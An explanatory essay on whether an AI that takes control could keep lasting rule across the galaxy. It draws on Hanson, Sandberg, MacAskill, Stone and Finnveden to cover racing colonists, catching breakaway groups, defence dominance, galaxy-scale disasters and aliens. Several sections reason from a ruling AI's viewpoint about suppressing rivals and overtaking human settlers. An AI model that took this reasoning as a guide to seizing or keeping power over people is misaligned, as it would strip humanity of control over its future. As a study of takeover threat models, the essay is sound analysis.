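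For example, suppose all seeds travel 10 light years at half the speed of light, which takes 20 years, and one in ten survives. A patient colony grows for 80 years, then launches 1,000 seeds, of which 100 arrive. A hasty colony grows for 20 years, then launches 10 seeds, of which one arrives. The patient colonists multiply a hundredfold every century, while the hasty ones only replace themselves. But the hasty colonists advance 10 light years every 40 years, so they reach stars 1,000 light years away 6,000 years before the patient ones.

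Hanson's model gives the same result in general. At the leading edge, on average only one seed from each colony survives to found another. If more seeds regularly survived, some of the colonists' descendants could trade part of that growth for speed and pull ahead. A colony that spent its resources on forests, or on careful checks of its successors, would fall behind.

The race has this effect only over many generations. With hops of 10 light years, a line of colonies needs about 10,000 generations to cross the galaxy. If each new colony had a one-in-10,000 chance of a lasting change in its goal, there would be a 63% chance of at least one such change along the way.

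A ruling AI could avoid most of these generations. Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013) considers sending probes from one place to far more destinations than usual. Sandberg's *Space races* (2018) explains that a civilisation could use a small fraction of a solar system to send probes to every reachable galaxy, and those probes could then repeat the process to reach every star. With two generations instead of 10,000, the chance of a change falls from 63% to 0.02%.

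MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to all the galaxies beyond it. Each spacecraft could carry an AI and tiny robots, which would build industry and a radio telescope to receive further instructions.

Flying directly to a destination also removes much of the advantage of haste. Hasty colonists gain time by shortening their stops, but they cannot overtake a loyal probe that never stops and already flies at the highest practical speed. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, writes that our descendants' behaviour in space will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. An AI that took control before anyone left the solar system could provide this coordination. If several rulers were racing to the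 stars, or if settlers had already left, the selection that Hanson describes would be much harder to prevent.

### Chasing a breakaway group

A ruler that bans unauthorised departures may still fail to stop one. *Outrunning the law* (Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2015) concludes that competing groups in deep space would most likely either flee their pursuers at a significant fraction of the speed of light or expand rapidly to claim as many resources as possible.

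Suppose a group flees at 99% of the speed of light, and a year later the ruler sends a ship after it at 99.9%. By then the group is 0.99 light years ahead. The pursuers gain 0.009 light years each year, so they need 110 years to catch up. If they fly at the same speed as the group, they never do.

At the same speeds, the length of the chase is proportional to the head start. A head start of 1,000 years leads to a chase of 110,000 years, which is longer than light takes to cross the galaxy. The group might easily get that head start if it left from a settlement 1,000 light years from the ruler and no closer settlement responded.

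The faster ship needs about 3.5 times as much energy per kilogram. It also faces greater danger from dust and gas, because each collision releases more energy. Sandberg expects these dangers to limit everyone's speed, so no one could catch a fugitive in flight if it was flying at that limit. Hanson's own model assumes that colonists already move as fast as they can sustain. In a 1998 e-mail about it, he wrote that the resources needed to catch those who get ahead grow roughly exponentially with their lead.

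But a fugitive that wants to build anything has to stop. In the example with a one-year head start, it would have about 11 months before the pursuers arrived if it stopped at a star 10 light years away, but only 33 days at a star 100 light years away. It would therefore do best to stop early if it could fortify a star system within a few months, and otherwise to keep flying.

Early settlers with slow ships would be much easier to catch. At 1% of the speed of light, a ship takes 1,000 years to travel 10 light years, while a ship at half the speed of light takes 20. An AI with the faster ship could leave 900 years later and still arrive first. People who left Earth shortly before an AI takeover might therefore find the AI already at their destination.

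When two groups start together and each can see what the other is doing, Sandberg expects the one with more resources to win every destination, because it can copy the weaker group's launches and use its extra energy to fly faster. But the stronger group can still lose by choosing badly. In one of his examples, it uses 80% of a solar system's resources to fly straight to a target 200 light years away, and arrives after 240 years. The weaker group would need 361 years to fly there directly, but it arrives after 214 years by first settling nearby stars and using their resources to build faster ships. The stronger group could have prevented this by claiming the nearby stars itself.

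The expansion of the universe allows a more permanent escape. Distant galaxies are receding, and some that a ship could reach by leaving today will be unreachable for ships that leave later. A fugitive that gets to one of these galaxies cannot be caught by pursuers that leave after it has become unreachable.

### When defence is easier than attack

Defence dominance means holding territory takes far fewer resources than capturing it. MacAskill notes that castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until attackers found new weapons. At technological maturity there would be no new weapons to find, so an advantage defenders held then could last.

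Beren Millidge argues in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* that defenders would usually have the advantage, though he says he is not a physicist and could easily be wrong about specific points. Attackers' supply lines would be far longer than on Earth, and an invasion fleet would have to slow down when it arrived. By Sandberg's figures, a ship arriving at 99.5% of the speed of light must start with about 20 kilograms for every kilogram it delivers, even with a perfect engine.

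An attacker could avoid having to slow down by using lasers or very fast projectiles. A laser beam arrives without warning, but the attacker has to guess where its target will be. If the two sides are 10 light years apart, the attacker sees the target as it was 10 years ago, and the beam takes another 10 years to arrive. The attacker can easily predict a planet's position over those 20 years but would find it very hard to hit a habitat that changes course at random.

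A projectile can steer towards its target, but it travels more slowly than the light from its launch, so defenders may see it coming. The warning depends on distance and speed:

| Distance | Warning at 90% of light speed | Warning at 99.9% of light speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 light years, between nearby stars | 13 months | Less than 4 days |
| 100,000 light years, across the galaxy | 11,000 years | 100 years |
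| 2.5 million light years, between neighbouring galaxies | 278,000 years | 2,500 years |

If defenders had a year's warning, changing the projectile's sideways speed by one metre per second would move its path by about 32,000 kilometres, more than twice the width of the Earth. If they had four days' warning, the same change would move it by only about 300 kilometres. The case for defence dominance is therefore much stronger between galaxies than between neighbouring stars, where a ruler is most likely to fight its first breakaway group.

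Defenders could also make conquest unprofitable. Sandberg assumes that they can destroy their own resources before an invader takes them. Suppose a star system holds 100 units of resources and invading it uses up 30. If the defenders can destroy 90 units, the invader uses 30 to gain 10. This would deter an AI that only wanted more resources, but not one that attacked to prevent a future rival, because a ruined star system would serve that purpose just as well.

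If star systems are easy to defend, borders could become fixed almost as soon as settlers arrive. MacAskill points out that the first allocation would then have a lasting effect. If each star went to whoever reached it first, the groups that were strongest when settlement began could keep nearly everything. If an authority auctioned the stars, the richest groups could do the same. Later trades and gifts would change the division, but it would still depend heavily on the first allocation.

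Fixed borders would protect a ruler's territory, but they would also protect a rival that had fortified even one star. They would protect one of the ruler's own settlements in much the same way if it adopted a different goal. The ruler would still control most of the territory, but it would no longer be a singleton.

The ruler therefore has a strong reason to reach every star first. A breakaway group that arrived later would find each one occupied, and the ruler would then have the defender's advantage.

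### Whether one settlement could endanger all the others

A patchwork of territories would be stable only if no settlement could destroy the rest. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), Jordan Stone argues that some disasters could spread through a galaxy. A settlement might release self-replicating machines that hunt down other civilisations, or create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact. It might also trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the laws of physics that would spread at the speed of light.

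More settlements would then mean more danger. Suppose 100 million star systems each have one chance in a trillion per year of starting such a disaster. Together they have one chance in 10,000 per year, so the civilisation would last about 10,000 years on average. For a 90% chance of lasting a million years, each system's yearly risk would have to be about one in 10^15.

This calculation treats the star systems as independent actors, which is how Stone thinks of a civilisation spread over such distances. If the actors were all loyal copies of one AI with good reason never to start such a disaster, adding more copies might add very little risk. But if the AI misunderstood some physics, any copy could cause a disaster by accident, and every copy might make the same mistake.

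Stone thinks that preventing these disasters might require a superintelligence, or a coordinated group of them, that could observe all activity in the galaxy. It would have to be in place before the first settlers left, because they might start an expansion that nobody could supervise. Anyone who accepts this argument has a reason to want a singleton, whatever they think of its goal.

A commenter on Stone's post replies that superintelligence would almost certainly come before an interstellar civilisation and would have plenty of time to take control of the territory. Stone answers that AI could speed up technology enough to make an interstellar mission possible before superintelligence arrives. He accepts that later ships could almost certainly catch up with such a mission, but says the settlers might resist rule by an AI.

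Another commenter argues that, unless we are very wrong about physics, a civilisation becomes virtually invulnerable once it has built a Dyson swarm, a vast cloud of solar collectors around a star. The commenter considers galaxy-scale disasters a small, neglected risk and says it is an exaggeration that they will probably doom the future. Stone's long calculation depends on such disasters being physically possible, because otherwise the yearly risk is zero however many settlements there are.

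A third commenter points out that two probes flying apart at close to the speed of light could eventually be beyond the reach of any single disaster, since nothing can spread faster than light. Some settlements could therefore survive even if vacuum decay destroyed the rest. This would not help a ruler that wanted to control all of them, because settlements too far apart to be hit by the same disaster would also be too far apart for orders to pass between them.

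### Alien civilisations

A ruler can prevent competitors from arising in its own territory, but an alien civilisation might already be powerful when the two first meet. In 2021 Robin Hanson and three co-authors proposed a model of "grabby" aliens, which expand quickly, visibly change the regions they occupy, and prevent new civilisations from appearing there. If such civilisations eventually fill the universe, later ones cannot evolve, which would explain why humans appeared so early in the universe's history.

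An AI that expanded and suppressed every newcomer would be grabby. It would keep its territory free of young rivals but would eventually meet others that had done the same. Finnveden and colleagues cite Cook's 2022 extension of the model and conclude that we will probably not see another civilisation for billions of years, even on assumptions quite favourable to aliens.

When two expanding civilisations would meet depends on how far apart they are. Suppose there is an average of one civilisation per cube of space a billion light years on each side. If their positions are random, Sandberg's formula puts the nearest neighbour about 550 million light years away on average. Two civilisations that far apart would meet after about 275 million years if both began expanding today at almost the speed of light. If civilisations were rare enough, the expansion of the universe would keep them apart for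 ever.

Meeting aliens might not end the AI's control. If neither side could take occupied territory, both would stop expanding where they met. If conquest were possible, the larger civilisation might win. A commenter on Stone's post argues that aliens are unlikely to have much better technology, because all mature civilisations would have similar knowledge of physics. Stone replies that equal technology might not protect the AI from aliens who triggered vacuum decay.

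The danger from aliens is small in any one year but may become large over time. MacAskill thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe if all life from Earth disappeared. If the chance of their arrival is the same every year and reaches 50% over 150 billion years, the yearly chance is about one in 200 billion. That risk is negligible for an AI trying to keep control for a million years, but very serious over a trillion.

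Finnveden and colleagues cite a prediction that in about 150 billion years the universe will enter an Era of Isolation, when the expansion of space will make it impossible to travel beyond the nearest few dozen galaxies. A ruler that controlled its whole group of galaxies by then would never meet an outsider again. The total hazard from aliens is therefore finite, which is one of the conditions for lasting control.

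### Natural disasters and the end of usable energy

Natural disasters are a smaller problem. Finnveden and colleagues cite Toby Ord's estimate that such disasters have about a one-in-10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity or causing a collapse from which it never recovers. This is about one in a million per year, so an AI as fragile as humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving them for a million years. It would have to be about ten times safer to have a 90% chance.

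An AI civilisation should be much safer from natural disasters than humans are. Diseases could not infect it. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions are mainly dangerous to humans because the dust they throw up could block sunlight for years and kill the plants we depend on. An AI could use nuclear power or stored energy until the dust cleared. An even larger asteroid could melt the Earth's surface, but such impacts are far rarer, and an advanced civilisation could probably detect and deflect the asteroid. Settlements around other stars would protect the AI from anything that happened to the Earth.

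Even an AI with no competitors and a perfectly stable goal could not act for ever, because it would eventually run out of usable energy. Under the second law of thermodynamics, energy spreads out until it can no longer do work. Some speculative theories also predict a Big Rip, in which the expansion of space would tear everything apart, but standard cosmology does not.

An AI that wanted to do as much computation as possible would have a reason to save most of its energy for the distant future, because computers can do more with the same energy in colder surroundings and the universe is still cooling. Sandberg writes that using resources too early could reduce their value by a factor of 10^30. But the AI would have to guard its unused resources while it waited. It would also have to set rules for distant settlements before losing contact with them, or they might waste their share in early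 conflicts.

Finnveden and colleagues give different levels of confidence for different periods:

| Period | Main difficulties | Their view |
|---|---|---|
| Millions of years on Earth | Changes in the AI's own goal | Especially confident that stability is possible |
| Billions of years | Space travel, aliens and unexpected physical events | Less confident, with no separate figure |
| A trillion years | The same difficulties for much longer | More likely than not to be possible, setting aliens aside |

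They add that the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20% that a trillion-year stable society is possible. They think aliens are the most likely thing to end an otherwise lasting lock-in. They are cautious about physics, because the universe is only about 13 billion years old and people have studied it scientifically for just a few hundred years.
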